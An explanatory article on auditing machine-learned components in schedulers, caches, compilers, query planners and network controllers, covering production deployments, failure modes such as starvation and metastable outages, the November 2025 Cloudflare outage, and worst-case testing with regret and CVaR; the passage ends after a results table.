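# Auditing learned components in schedulers, caches, compilers and other computing infrastructure

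## Learned components in computing infrastructure

Operating systems, databases, compilers and the systems that run data centres are part of a layer of software between the programs people use and the hardware that runs them. This layer shares out processor time, memory, storage and network capacity, making small decisions at a very high rate. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand, as *heuristics* that give a good enough decision quickly without computing the best one. A *learned component* is a part of this software whose decision rule came from data or an automated search rather than being written by a person. Since about 2020, a few large operators have put learned components into everyday use.

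### What the software decides

A scheduler decides which work runs where, and when. On a phone that plays music while a map redraws, the scheduler picks which program gets the processor for the next few milliseconds, and if it picks badly the music stutters. In a data centre, the scheduler chooses between whole machines. Google's cluster manager, Borg, scores the available machines for each task and uses the scores to choose one, according to *Intelligent Load Balancing in Cloud Computer Systems* (2025).

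A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory. A large photo opens faster the second time because the operating system has kept the file's contents in memory. As *LearnedCache* (Qi, 2026) explains, Linux holds files in blocks called pages, usually 4,096 bytes each, and an eviction policy chooses which pages to drop when memory runs short.

A query planner chooses how a database runs each query. Suppose a shop's website lists one customer's orders from last month. The database can look up the customer and fetch that person's orders, or it can scan every order from the month and pick out the customer's. Both give the same list, but one may take a thousand times as long as the other. The planner estimates how much work each alternative would take and picks the one with the least. These estimates are often badly wrong. Tian's *Query Optimization in the Wild*, a 2026 review from inside Microsoft,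 reports that planners now aim more to avoid terrible plans than to find the best one.

A congestion controller sets how fast a device sends data into a network. During a video call on a busy home connection, data piles up and gets lost if the device sends too fast, and the picture blurs if it sends too slowly.

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. One of its many choices is whether to inline a function, which means pasting the function's code into the place that calls it instead of leaving a jump to a shared copy. This choice affects how much space a phone's browser takes up and how fast the browser runs.

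Heuristics dominate all five because exact answers are mostly impractical or impossible to compute. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The ideal cache policy evicts whatever will go unused for longest, which requires knowing future requests. When Qi replayed recorded traffic from Twitter's caches, two simple rules in the Linux kernel fell up to about 40 percentage points short of the ideal hit rate. A policy's *regret* is the gap between its result and the best achievable under the same conditions, and some of that 40-point gap can't be closed without knowing future requests. In his slides, *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Google compiler engineer Mircea Trofin writes that heuristics "empirically do OK, sometimes they don't, that's OK".

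### Policy and mechanism

System designers separate *policy*, the part that decides what to do, from *mechanism*, the part that does it. In a cache, the policy selects the page to drop, and the mechanism writes any unsaved changes to disk and frees the memory. Learned components almost always replace only the policy.

A bad model can do less harm when the system clearly separates the model's choices from the code that ensures correctness. LLVM, the open-source compiler that Google uses, checks whether inlining a call is legal before it consults any policy, so the policy chooses only between two correct programs. Trofin generalizes this into a guideline that machine learning should pick among alternatives that all preserve correctness. A poor choice then only makes the program larger or slower. Not every system separates the two this clearly.

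### How a component learns

In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match examples with known answers. YouTube's cache policy, HALP, compares two stored pieces of video and predicts which one viewers will request again first. The next request for either piece provides the known answer. The system stores these completed comparisons and updates its model after every 1,024 of them (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning replaces known answers with a reward, a number that measures how well things went. In Trofin's outline for compilers, the training loop starts with a policy, observes it at work, compares the result with the existing heuristic (the *baseline*) to get a reward, uses the reward to produce another policy, and repeats. The reward for program size is a count of bytes, but a reward for speed is much harder to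 obtain because benchmarks are slow to run and may not resemble real use.

### Three forms

Some learned components are hardware predictors. A processor's branch predictor, for example, guesses which way a program will go at its next branch, then updates small tables on the chip according to whether the guess was right. This training happens on the customer's own machine and continues for as long as the processor is running programs.

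Other components are trained models that the software consults while it runs. In HALP, an ordinary heuristic proposes four candidates for eviction from the cache, and a small neural network with a single hidden layer chooses among them in three pairwise comparisons. The network continues training in service. Engineers train LLVM's inlining network offline and then build it into the compiler, where it stays fixed and decides whether to inline each call.

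The remaining form is ordinary code that an automated search produced. A language model proposes programs, an *evaluator* scores them, and the search keeps and varies those that score well. The code runs without a model once installed. Google's Borg scheduler uses a rule produced this way, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average.

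### Where the definition strains

Microsoft's QO-Advisor, which steers the query planner of an internal data system named SCOPE, contains a component similar to a threshold fitted by regression, in the statistical sense of fitting a line or curve to data. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes a daily process in which one model suggests switching a single planner rule on or off, and a linear regression model then accepts or rejects the suggestion. Accepted suggestions go into a file of hints, which the planner reads without using either model. The acceptance model's coefficients come from data and determine which changes reach customers' jobs, so both the model and the hints it accepts are learned components.

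An auto-tuned constant is harder to classify, since engineers have always set constants by running benchmarks. The constant is not learned if an engineer chose the value after looking at the results, but it is learned if an optimiser picked the value and it went straight in, even though the formula around it is not learned. Tian mentions work at Microsoft that tunes the constants of SQL Server's cost model this way. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a cache policy named S4-FIFO, in which a model trained on 4,140 recorded workloads periodically chooses the settings of a hand-written eviction rule. The model is a learned component, but the eviction rule is still a heuristic.

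The older cache algorithm ARC is closer to the boundary between learned and hand-written components. It resizes its queues as requests arrive, so data shapes its behaviour, but a person wrote the resizing rule. A chip designer also wrote the hardware predictor's update rule, so the two differ only in degree. The predictor's stored values make up most of its rule, whereas data in ARC only adjusts a setting within a fixed rule.

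A rule that a language model wrote and an engineer then edited can be hard to classify. Chen and colleagues let a language model write the logic of an inlining rule while a separate tuner searched for its constants. The result had 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's manual version. Such a rule is still learned if an engineer only tidies the variable names, but it becomes a heuristic if the engineer rewrites it until every branch has a reason that a colleague could dispute. Plenty of real code will fall between these cases. Language models also write a great deal of ordinary software, and a definition of learned components that included all of it would be useless. The inlining rule differs from that software because a program selected it by score from a large number of candidates.

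### The case for replacing heuristics

The LDOS project, a collaboration of four American universities to build a "learning directed" operating system, makes the case most fully. Its article *LDOS*, published by ACM's operating systems group, SIGOPS, begins with the age of current policies. Linux still schedules processors with an algorithm first proposed in 1995, and its default congestion controller is 20 years old. The team finds three flaws in how such policies work.

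These rules are rigid because each has built-in assumptions about workloads and hardware, and no principled way to adapt when those assumptions fail. In the team's example, a consumer robot navigates well until someone starts an object-detection program alongside the navigation software. The scheduler then misses the navigation software's deadlines and the robot fails, even though the hardware has spare capacity.

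Parts of Linux make decisions in isolation. One part merges identical memory pages to save space, while another tries to keep data near the processor that uses it. The merging code doesn't take placement into account, so it can leave a page far from the processor that needs it. Linux also mixes policy with mechanism, which makes useful measurements hard to reach from outside the subsystem that collects them. For example, the processor scheduler doesn't use storage or network data, so it wastes time on tasks that are only waiting for a disk.

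Only the complaint about rigidity is a direct argument for learning. Better interfaces would also help a hand-written scheduler, and people can write heuristics that coordinate with each other. The LDOS team would presumably reply that no person can write a good rule that accounts for so many signals at once. That is plausible, and the team points to successes in query planning and traffic engineering, but those are other domains.

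The team concedes three difficulties. First, learned policies need a great deal of data, and collecting detailed measurements from a live system slows it down. Second, a bad decision deep in an operating system may be catastrophic and hard to detect, unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a person can often spot. Third, gathering inputs and running a model take time, which can cancel the benefit. Song and colleagues report that an earlier learned cache policy, which scored 64 objects at each eviction, would have increased YouTube's processor time by about 19.2 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for HALP, which scores four.

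### What is running and what is research

Adoption is patchy. Xia and colleagues write that most, if not all, production caches still use heuristics, and that very few of the "smart" alternatives have been adopted. Tian describes the database industry as hesitant, and distinguishes replacing the whole planner with a model (a "heart transplant") from adjusting the existing one (a "pacemaker"). The systems in service take the second approach. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists learned replacements for two heuristics, inlining for size and register allocation (choosing which values stay in the processor's fastest storage). More recently, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that code found by search improved how Google's Spanner database merges its stored files.

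| Component | Form | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg scheduling rule | searched code | in production for over a year by May 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| LLVM inlining for size | frozen network | in Google's Fuchsia system from about 2020, Chrome on Android from mid-2022 | Trofin |
| LLVM register allocation | frozen network | in Google services such as Search from 2022 | Trofin |
| HALP, YouTube cache | network that keeps training | in production since early 2022 | Song and colleagues |
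| QO-Advisor, Microsoft SCOPE | hints from offline models | on by default in 2022 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Spanner file merging | searched code | 20 per cent less excess writing, reported May 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Magellan inlining rule | searched code | research, tested on more than ten production programs | Chen and colleagues |
| S4-FIFO cache | model that sets a heuristic's parameters | research, tested on 1,035 recorded workloads | Xia and colleagues |
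| LearnedCache | small model inside the Linux kernel | research | Qi |

The only evidence for each production entry is the operator's own account. Language models that make the run-time decisions themselves are further from production use. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) calls such methods "emerging", and Tian notes that their cost and unpredictability keep them out of the planner's critical path.

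### The Linux kernel proposal

Linux matters more than any single company's system because it runs nearly everywhere, but the evidence on its learned components is the thinnest. In *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (March 2026), Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM proposes a common library that would let any part of the kernel use a model's recommendations. Kernel code cannot directly use floating-point arithmetic, which most models need, so the model would run outside the kernel as an ordinary program. A proxy inside the kernel would pass it data, apply its recommendations and estimate whether they helped.

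The proxy would switch between four modes. In emergency mode, the kernel ignores the model and uses its existing code as a *fallback*, a simpler policy that takes over when the learned one misbehaves. In learning mode, the kernel tries the model's advice on some operations to gauge how good it is. In collaboration mode, it applies the advice to half of the operations, and in recommendation mode, it relies on the advice once that beats the human-made algorithm. Every switch depends on measuring how well the advice works, but Dubeyko doesn't specify how to measure this.

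Dubeyko had posted the code as a request for comments on 6 February 2026, with a test driver and a test application but no real use. Jonathan Corbet (2026) replied on the kernel mailing list, asking for documentation and "a real user for this facility". Dubeyko named two candidates, one of them the clean-up of old data in certain file systems. Jan Kara, another kernel developer, saw a problem with it. A kernel short of memory may need to write data to disk to free some. If that write has to wait for an outside model, the model may itself need memory before it can produce a result.

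In the same discussion, Chris Mason (2026) thought that BPF, an existing facility for loading small, checked programs into a running kernel, would supply "99%" of what Dubeyko wanted. Mason asked for a working example that improved on the kernel's own decisions. By early December, no second version of the series or merge into the kernel had turned up.

Qi's LearnedCache, from May 2026, is close to the example Mason described. It runs a very small model through BPF, with whole-number weights that avoid the floating-point problem, though it needs a modified kernel. One variant raised throughput by up to 40 per cent over the kernel's newer policy on a standard benchmark, but was too slow to use on the recorded Twitter workloads. A variant that needs less computation beat the same kernel policy on three of the Twitter workloads and lost on two. The tests were easier than the conditions on most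 servers, because each workload had its own model, trained on an earlier run of the same workload.

### What an audit is

An *audit* is an examination, by someone other than the builder, of what a component decides, the evidence on which its operator accepted it, and the limits placed on it. What an auditor can examine depends on the component's form. An auditor can read the Borg rule line by line, but has to examine the evaluator and the workloads it scored to learn why the rule was accepted. LLVM's inlining network has a numbered public release, so an outsider can test the same network that the compiler uses. HALP begins with random weights and retrains on live requests, and Song and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to manage separate model versions. Retraining also makes HALP harder to audit, because the network that made yesterday's decisions may no longer exist.

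## What a wrong decision can break

How closely to examine a learned component depends on what it can damage. If YouTube's cache drops the wrong piece of video, the next viewer waits slightly longer for the same video. The options in such a decision all lead to the same result and differ only in how much time, memory or money they use. Other decisions affect correctness (whether the result is right) or availability (whether the service runs at all). For example, if a filter misjudges whether a website's visitor is a person or a program, it shuts out a customer or lets in an attacker.

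Most arguments that learned components are safe, including Trofin's guideline for compilers, are based on the claim that a wrong decision affects only speed. But a decision that slows one component can have other effects, depending partly on what the rest of the system does when something runs late.

### The argument for harmlessness

The usual claim is that a component choosing only among legal options can cost performance and nothing else. It needs five premises:

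1. Every option open to the component is legal, so the program gives the same answer whichever one it picks.
2. A late answer is still a right answer.
3. The harm from a bad choice stays small and ends soon after the choice.
4. No single user bears so much of the cost that, for them, the service has stopped.
5. The code that feeds and runs the model can't do damage of its own.

Engineers can often make the first premise true by design, as LLVM does with its legality check on inlining. Processors do something similar by discarding the results of a wrong branch guess, though traces of the discarded work can leak information. The rest of the argument mostly holds for inlining too. Schedulers and caches are harder cases because other programs wait while they decide.

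### Starvation and missed deadlines

A scheduler may legally choose any task that is ready to run, so it could pass over the same task forever without making an illegal choice. Engineers call this starvation, and Linux treats it as a fault. Users can load a replacement scheduler through a framework named sched_ext. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel restores its default scheduler if a runnable task stalls, just as it does after an error.

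A much shorter delay is enough to cause a failure when software has a deadline. The robot in the LDOS article failed because its navigation software ran late. The second premise is therefore false for software with deadlines.

Other resources can run out in the same way. A service given less capacity runs more slowly, and below some point it stops. On 14 December 2020, Google's automated quota system cut the capacity of the service that identifies users when they log in, and people lost access to Gmail, YouTube and Google's cloud services. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports that Google blamed a "zero" error, and SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* puts the outage at 47 minutes. The quota system was not a learned component, but operators now give learned components jobs like dividing up capacity.

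### Audit records that depend on a scheduler

In computer security, a scheduler's choices can determine whether another program's output is correct. A provenance system records which program opened which file or started which process, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. The kernel puts these events into a buffer, and a separate program writes them from the buffer to disk. If the scheduler gives that program too little processor time, the buffer overflows and events are lost.

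*No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027), a paper for an April 2027 conference, describes a staged attack that exploits this. The test used Sysdig, a common open-source recorder, with Linux's default scheduler. A decoy program flooded the buffer by scanning a system directory with five threads, which any user may do. Meanwhile, the attacker compressed a secret folder, uploaded it to a remote server and overwrote a maintenance script with a malicious one. Sysdig lost nearly all events during those operations, so the reconstructed history left them out, even though the scheduler had made only legal choices.

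The team's remedy is Venus, a learned scheduler that runs through sched_ext. It sorts tasks into four queues. Three of them have a waiting time that must pass before the queue can run again, which limits how fast a task in that queue can generate events. A small neural network assigns each task to a queue, using 11 measurements of the task and the recorder. During training, the network's reward is the sum of two terms:

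- loss term = −(events lost ÷ events generated), measured in the next cycle
- speed term = C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + 1), where C₁ and C₂ are the idle periods before the task runs in this cycle and the next

The loss term penalises gaps in the record. Without the speed term, the network could avoid these gaps by throttling every program that produces events.

In a heavy file-scanning test with Sysdig, the default scheduler lost 39 per cent of events, and two other schedulers, LAVD and Rusty, lost over 98 per cent. The team observed no lost events with Venus in that test or any other. However, in the two most demanding tests with Sysdig, Venus ran about 49 per cent slower than the default scheduler, which had saved time by letting events drop.

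Mao and colleagues prove a limit on waiting for the three queues that have a waiting time, but they don't guarantee that records will be complete. None of these queues goes longer without running than s × N × (longest waiting time ÷ shortest waiting time), where s is the length of a turn on the processor and N is the number of queues. The proof doesn't cover the fourth queue, which runs only when none of the other three is ready. For the three it covers, the proof rules out permanent starvation, but the limit is loose. In the configurations that the team built to test the worst case, it allows a task to take between 10,000 and a million times as long as it would under simple turn-taking. Even at the lower figure, a one-second job could take nearly three hours. Measured slowdowns were much smaller, at no more than about 17 times in three of the six configurations.

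The failures were hard to predict from training results. One variant of Venus, which lacked measurements of the recorder, prevented losses in training with 50 scanning processes but lost 55 per cent of events in a test with 288. Two more variants, one with too few queues and one with waiting times that were too short, also became stable in training and then lost up to 60 and 69 per cent respectively. An auditor who saw only the training records could have approved all three.

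It's also unclear how much the learning contributes. The team built a version with the same queues but with hand-written thresholds instead of the network, and it avoided losses too. Venus was 12 per cent faster than this version when used with Sysdig, and under 1 per cent faster with a second recorder, eAudit. The queues, which people designed, seem to be the main reason the record stays complete, while the network mainly adds speed. The comparison favoured the thresholds, though, because the team tuned them on the test workloads, which the network never saw in training.

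The reward gives event loss and speed roughly equal weight. Mao and colleagues write that the loss term takes priority because it can fall without limit, but they define it as a proportion of events, so it can't fall below minus one. The term also treats all events alike, so losing the record of a secret upload lowers the reward no more than losing the record of a routine file read. The team acknowledges this second limitation.

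Falling back to the default scheduler doesn't fully solve the problem. If sched_ext removed Venus for misbehaving, the machine would keep running, but the recorder could start losing events again.

### Timeouts that cascade

The third premise, that harm stays small and ends quickly, does not hold when a system is running close to its limits. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache in front that handles 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which is ten times the load it can handle.

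A drop in the cache's hit rate can cause an outage in this system even if the cache keeps running. If the rate slips from 90 to 80 per cent, 600 requests a second reach the database, twice its capacity. A new eviction policy somewhat worse than the old one could cause that drop, even though eviction is the standard example of a decision that affects only speed.

Retries can keep an outage going. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step, with clients that normally send 30 and repeat any request still unanswered after four steps. The server recovers from a brief surge, but after a longer one, repeats fill the queue, the server wastes capacity on requests it has already answered, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. Engineers call a failure that sustains itself after its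 cause has gone a metastable failure.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the problem to scheduling. The server can recover if it keeps original requests and repeats in separate queues and serves the originals first. Either order is legal, but the choice can determine whether the service recovers.

Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, and retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade were metastable, and an incident at IBM lasted over three days. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, describes such failures as rare and says that existing defences handle the vast majority of problems. Both accounts can be right, because a rare kind of failure can still cause many of the worst outages.

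Most of the triggers that Huang and colleagues identify are load spikes, faulty configurations or software bugs, and none is a model's decision. Their evidence shows that slowness can lead to an outage, but not how often a learned policy causes one this way.

Some wrong decisions have effects that last a long time but don't spread. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) reports that since early 2024 Google's Borg has used predictions of how long virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical host, will run. About 88 per cent of them last less than an hour and together use 2 per cent of resources, while the few that run for more than 30 days use 18 per cent. One wrong prediction can therefore tie up a whole host for a long time, though the harm is limited to wasted capacity. Google's system keeps updating its predictions as the machines run, which lets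 it correct some of these mistakes.

### Fairness between tenants

Average performance can look good while one tenant, a customer or program sharing the hardware, does very badly. Venus ran 3.4 per cent faster on average than the default Linux scheduler across its main benchmarks. But when Mao and colleagues ran the web server Nginx in the background as a heavy source of events, the database program Redis received 98 per cent less processor share in one setting than under the default. Redis also produces many events, so the rules that protect the audit record held it back. Programs that produce few events often gained, by up to 39 per cent.

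These benchmarks ran on a single virtual machine with no paying customers, but a customer whose database got a fiftieth of its usual share would probably report an outage. Hand-written schedulers can fail this way too. With file scanning in the background, LAVD and Rusty slowed every foreground program by more than ten times, and Rusty completely stalled one of them, a compilation job.

### The code around the model

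A model needs other code to load it, collect its inputs and run it. Inside an operating system kernel, a bug in such code can crash the whole machine, as *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) explains. Linux therefore checks each BPF program before loading it, looking for errors such as illegal memory access, endless loops and division by zero. These checks don't test whether the program makes good decisions, so a scheduler can pass them all and still starve a task of CPU time.

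In a data centre, the code that supports a model may create a circular dependency. Companies commonly run models on dedicated servers, but Worah and Maas point out that Borg, Google's scheduler, would have had to schedule those servers. A failure in them could have brought down the scheduler they depended on. Google instead compiled the model into the scheduler, so each new version goes through the same testing and gradual release as any other change to the code. The model's median response time is also 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than a comparable setup with separate servers.

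### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare had no such process for the data that one of its models used. The company's machines, in hundreds of cities, sit between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management software includes a model that scores each request to help customers tell bots from people. The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to compute the score. Because bots change tactics quickly, a database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its entire network.

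At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database so that queries would run under individual users' accounts instead of a shared one, to allow finer control over access (Cloudflare, 2025). The change also made the descriptions of a second set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database. It therefore began to return duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size.

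The software reserved memory for features in advance, so it limited them to 200, well above the roughly 60 in use. The faulty file had more than 200. (Cloudflare doesn't explain how duplication produced that many, since twice 60 is only 120.) The company's newer proxy, the program that traffic passes through on its way to customers' sites, couldn't handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

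Cloudflare's report gives 11:20 as the start of significant failures, though its detailed timeline has the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. The network then repeatedly recovered and failed because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the same test, run from outside the company, succeeded at 11:35, failed at 11:40 and succeeded again at 11:45. This pattern and the coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, made the company's staff suspect an attack.

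At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by routing two affected services around the newer proxy. They stopped producing new feature files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had put a good older file in place and most traffic was flowing. All systems were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

Bot Management also failed on Cloudflare's older proxy, but the proxy kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers saw no error pages. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The newer proxy's crash was more disruptive but easier to detect, because a monitor that counted error pages would have missed the older proxy's failure.

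The model's predictions did not cause these failures. On the newer proxy, the software crashed before the model could score the requests. On the older one, requests received scores of zero because the system had failed to generate proper scores. In a follow-up in May 2026, Cloudflare blamed code that relied on its inputs always being valid and didn't handle the error when they weren't. An oversized file of hand-written rules could have caused the same crash.

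Machine learning did contribute indirectly, because Cloudflare sent out new files so often to keep the model's data fresh. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing a repeat, explains that new software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, while configuration changes such as the feature file reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare sent out a change to a security tool in the same fast way, and 28 per cent of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes.

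According to the same plan, the software could have contained the November failure by using safe default values when it couldn't read the file, or by letting traffic through when Bot Management failed. Cloudflare thinks that with either precaution, customers would probably not have noticed. The company now releases these files gradually, and its software keeps the old file if it can't read a new one.

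### How few incidents are public

No operator appears to have published a comparable account of an outage that began with a bad decision by a learned scheduler, cache, query planner or compiler policy. The closest available statistics come from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest machine-learning pipelines, the systems that prepare data and train models, and found that most did not centre on machine learning. In *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), Google engineer Mary McGlohon reports that 30 per cent of the outages in that study were inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent to distributed systems. Common causes were badly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

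That fits what happened at Cloudflare, although 30 per cent is not negligible. The study also covers a pipeline that trains models, which differs from a policy inside an operating system or database.

More detailed accounts exist, but companies often keep them private or disguise them. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a real machine-learning outage that seriously damaged a company, but the account was "anonymized and recast". Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. They had access to an internal report but don't name the platform.

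The public record is also biased towards crashes, because companies publish reports when customers notice an outage. Poor decisions that waste capacity or slow down a few users are much less likely to appear. The published reports can be vague, too. Huang and colleagues often had to judge for themselves what had happened, and some of the causes in their collection remain unspecified. A learned component could have played a part in one of those incidents without any outsider knowing. Operators also don't publish how many learned components run without trouble, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

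The lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that learned components rarely make harmful decisions. If all of Cloudflare's customers had been on the older proxy in November 2025, the faulty file would have produced wrong bot scores instead of error pages, and the company might never have published a report.

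## Good averages, bad cases and changing workloads

Operators usually accept a learned component because it beats the old heuristic on average, but an average can improve while some users get much worse service. Suppose a new query planner saves ten seconds on each of 18 daily reports but adds 30 seconds to another report and 50 seconds to one more. The total time falls by 100 seconds a day, so anyone who checks only the total will miss the two reports that got slower. Both are *regressions*, cases where the new component does worse than the baseline on the same workload.

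### Regret

A low score doesn't by itself show that a component is at fault. When a train enters a tunnel and a phone loses its signal, every congestion controller delivers almost nothing, however good its design. Regret allows for this by comparing a controller with the best result available under the same conditions:

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

Here e is a scenario, meaning a sequence of conditions such as the bandwidth of a link at each moment. J(π; e) is the expected total reward of controller π in that scenario, and π* is the best policy for that scenario in a chosen reference set. In the tunnel both terms are near zero, so the regret is too. If the controller scores 30 on a link where the best reference policy scores 90, the regret is 60.

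In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) say that tools that search for a controller's lowest reward often find outages in which no policy could succeed. Their tool, REGUARD, instead searches for cases with high regret.

### Searching for a controller's worst conditions

The team tested three research controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each piece of a streamed video. Sage, a congestion controller, adjusts its sending rate every 10 milliseconds using 69 measurements of the connection. Park assigns incoming jobs to ten servers, some fast and some slow.

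REGUARD trains a separate reinforcement-learning program to build scenarios in which the controller does worse than an established heuristic. The program builds each scenario one step at a time, for example by setting the link's bandwidth, delay and packet loss for the next interval. REGUARD runs the controller and several heuristics through the same scenario, each in its own copy of the network, and rewards the program by the amount the best heuristic outscores the controller. Operators can rule out implausible conditions, for instance by capping packet loss.

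On ordinary recorded traffic, Sage fell 1.7 per cent short of the best heuristic and Park 0.3 per cent. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, Sage's average shortfall was 63.8 per cent and Park's was 43.5 per cent. The paper's summary lists losses of 43 to 64 per cent for all three controllers, but in its detailed results Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale. Converted to a linear scale, that gap is more than 5,000 times as large as the one on ordinary traffic. Random testing also exposed much of Sage's weakness, with an average shortfall of 40.7 per cent.

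Each controller had a recognisable fault:

- **Sage** slowed down too much after trouble and recovered too slowly. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, its throughput was 94 per cent lower than that of BBR, a hand-written controller. In another scenario the link's bandwidth suddenly dropped, and Sage cut the number of packets it allowed in transit from 261 to 11. It took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier number, while BBR took 50 milliseconds.
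- **Park** sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 per cent on ordinary workloads, although at least one fast server was idle 98 per cent of the time.
- **Pensieve** kept requesting high-quality video over links that could not carry it.

How much of these losses could have been avoided depends on the reference used for comparison. Sage is compared with whichever of BBR and two older controllers did best in each scenario, which no operator could know in advance. BBR alone would still have avoided the 94 per cent loss. Pensieve's reference is less realistic because it uses the link's actual future bandwidth to work out the best choices for the next few pieces of video. Some of Pensieve's regret, like a cache's, therefore cannot be avoided without knowing the future.

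Hè and colleagues also prove a bound on the search:

regret found ≥ worst possible regret − ε − δ

The term ε is how far the outer search falls short of the best scenario for its purpose, and δ is the error from using an imperfect reference policy. A large regret is solid evidence of a fault, since anyone can replay the scenario. A small regret is weaker evidence of safety, because the proof assumes a limit on ε without showing that the search program meets it. A full proof about Sage would need a single mathematical model of its neural network, the Linux kernel's timing and the link, which the team considers intractable.

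### Why more training did not repair Sage

The usual remedy for a trained model's failures is fine-tuning, or further training on the cases it got wrong. Fine-tuning only partly restored Sage's throughput in the scenario where BBR had beaten it, and it made Sage worse on ordinary traffic, where its normally small gap grew about fifteenfold in the worst case. Sage uses the same parameters on every link, so an adjustment that makes it send more aggressively on lossy links also changes what it does on good ones.

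REGUARD adds rules around the neural network without changing it. In each bad scenario, the tool compares the controller's decisions with those of the heuristic that did better, and labels each one "abstain", "back off" or "push harder". A second program turns the labels into human-readable conditions. One rule raises Sage's sending rate by a small fixed step when packet loss is low but both the average and highest recent delivery rates are in the bottom tenth of their normal range. If no rule applies, Sage's decision stands. Such rules are a form of *guardrail*, a run-time check paired with an action to take when the check fails.

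The first set of rules removed 85 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park. Results on ordinary traffic also improved slightly. The team then ran the search again on the protected controllers, added the new failures to the evidence and relearned the rules. Over three rounds, Sage's average shortfall in the worst scenarios fell from 63.8 to 15.3 and then to 3.8 per cent, where it stayed. Running the rules raised Sage's decision time from 41 per cent to about half of its 10-millisecond interval.

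These are good results for such a simple repair, but the remaining 3.8 per cent is only what the same search could still find, and a different search might find more. Sage's reward also leaves out fairness between connections, which the team defers to future work, so these scores would not show whether a rule that makes Sage send more aggressively could take capacity from other people's traffic.

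### Measuring the tail

Regret is hard to use when a search has to score thousands of candidate policies, because finding the best achievable result for every workload takes too long. It is faster to run the new policy and the baseline on each workload and take the difference between their results. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is then the average of the worst few differences.

In the example of the 20 reports, the differences are −10 seconds for 18 reports, +30 for one and +50 for the last. The worst 10 per cent is two reports, so the CVaR at that level is (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = +40 seconds, even though the average difference is −5. The 90th percentile, the value that 90 per cent of the differences do not exceed, is −10, which looks like a saving and hides the two slowdowns. If the last report lost 500 seconds instead of 50, the 90th percentile would still be −10, but the CVaR would rise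 to +265.

A more cautious planner might save three seconds on 18 reports and one second on the other two. Its average difference is only −2.8 seconds, but its CVaR is −1 second because it saves time even in its worst cases. A negative CVaR also guarantees that a planner is faster on average, since the average difference over all cases can't be higher than the average over the worst ones.

### What happens when a search aims at the average

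*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, a framework in which a language model writes heuristics and receives each candidate's CVaR as feedback. Most such systems give the model the average score instead.

Their main example concerns requests to language models running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests arrive one at a time, and the heuristic accepts or rejects each one for a batch with limited room, without information about how many more will come. The goal is to maximize the total value of the accepted requests, where a request's value is proportional to its length. The baseline is first-come-first-served. The team generated heuristics using two days of recorded requests and tested them on five later days, with five runs for each objective.

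| What the search optimised | Average gain over baseline | Streams that did worse | Average change in worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average difference, with harder training streams | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| CVaR of differences (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
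| None (existing human design) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

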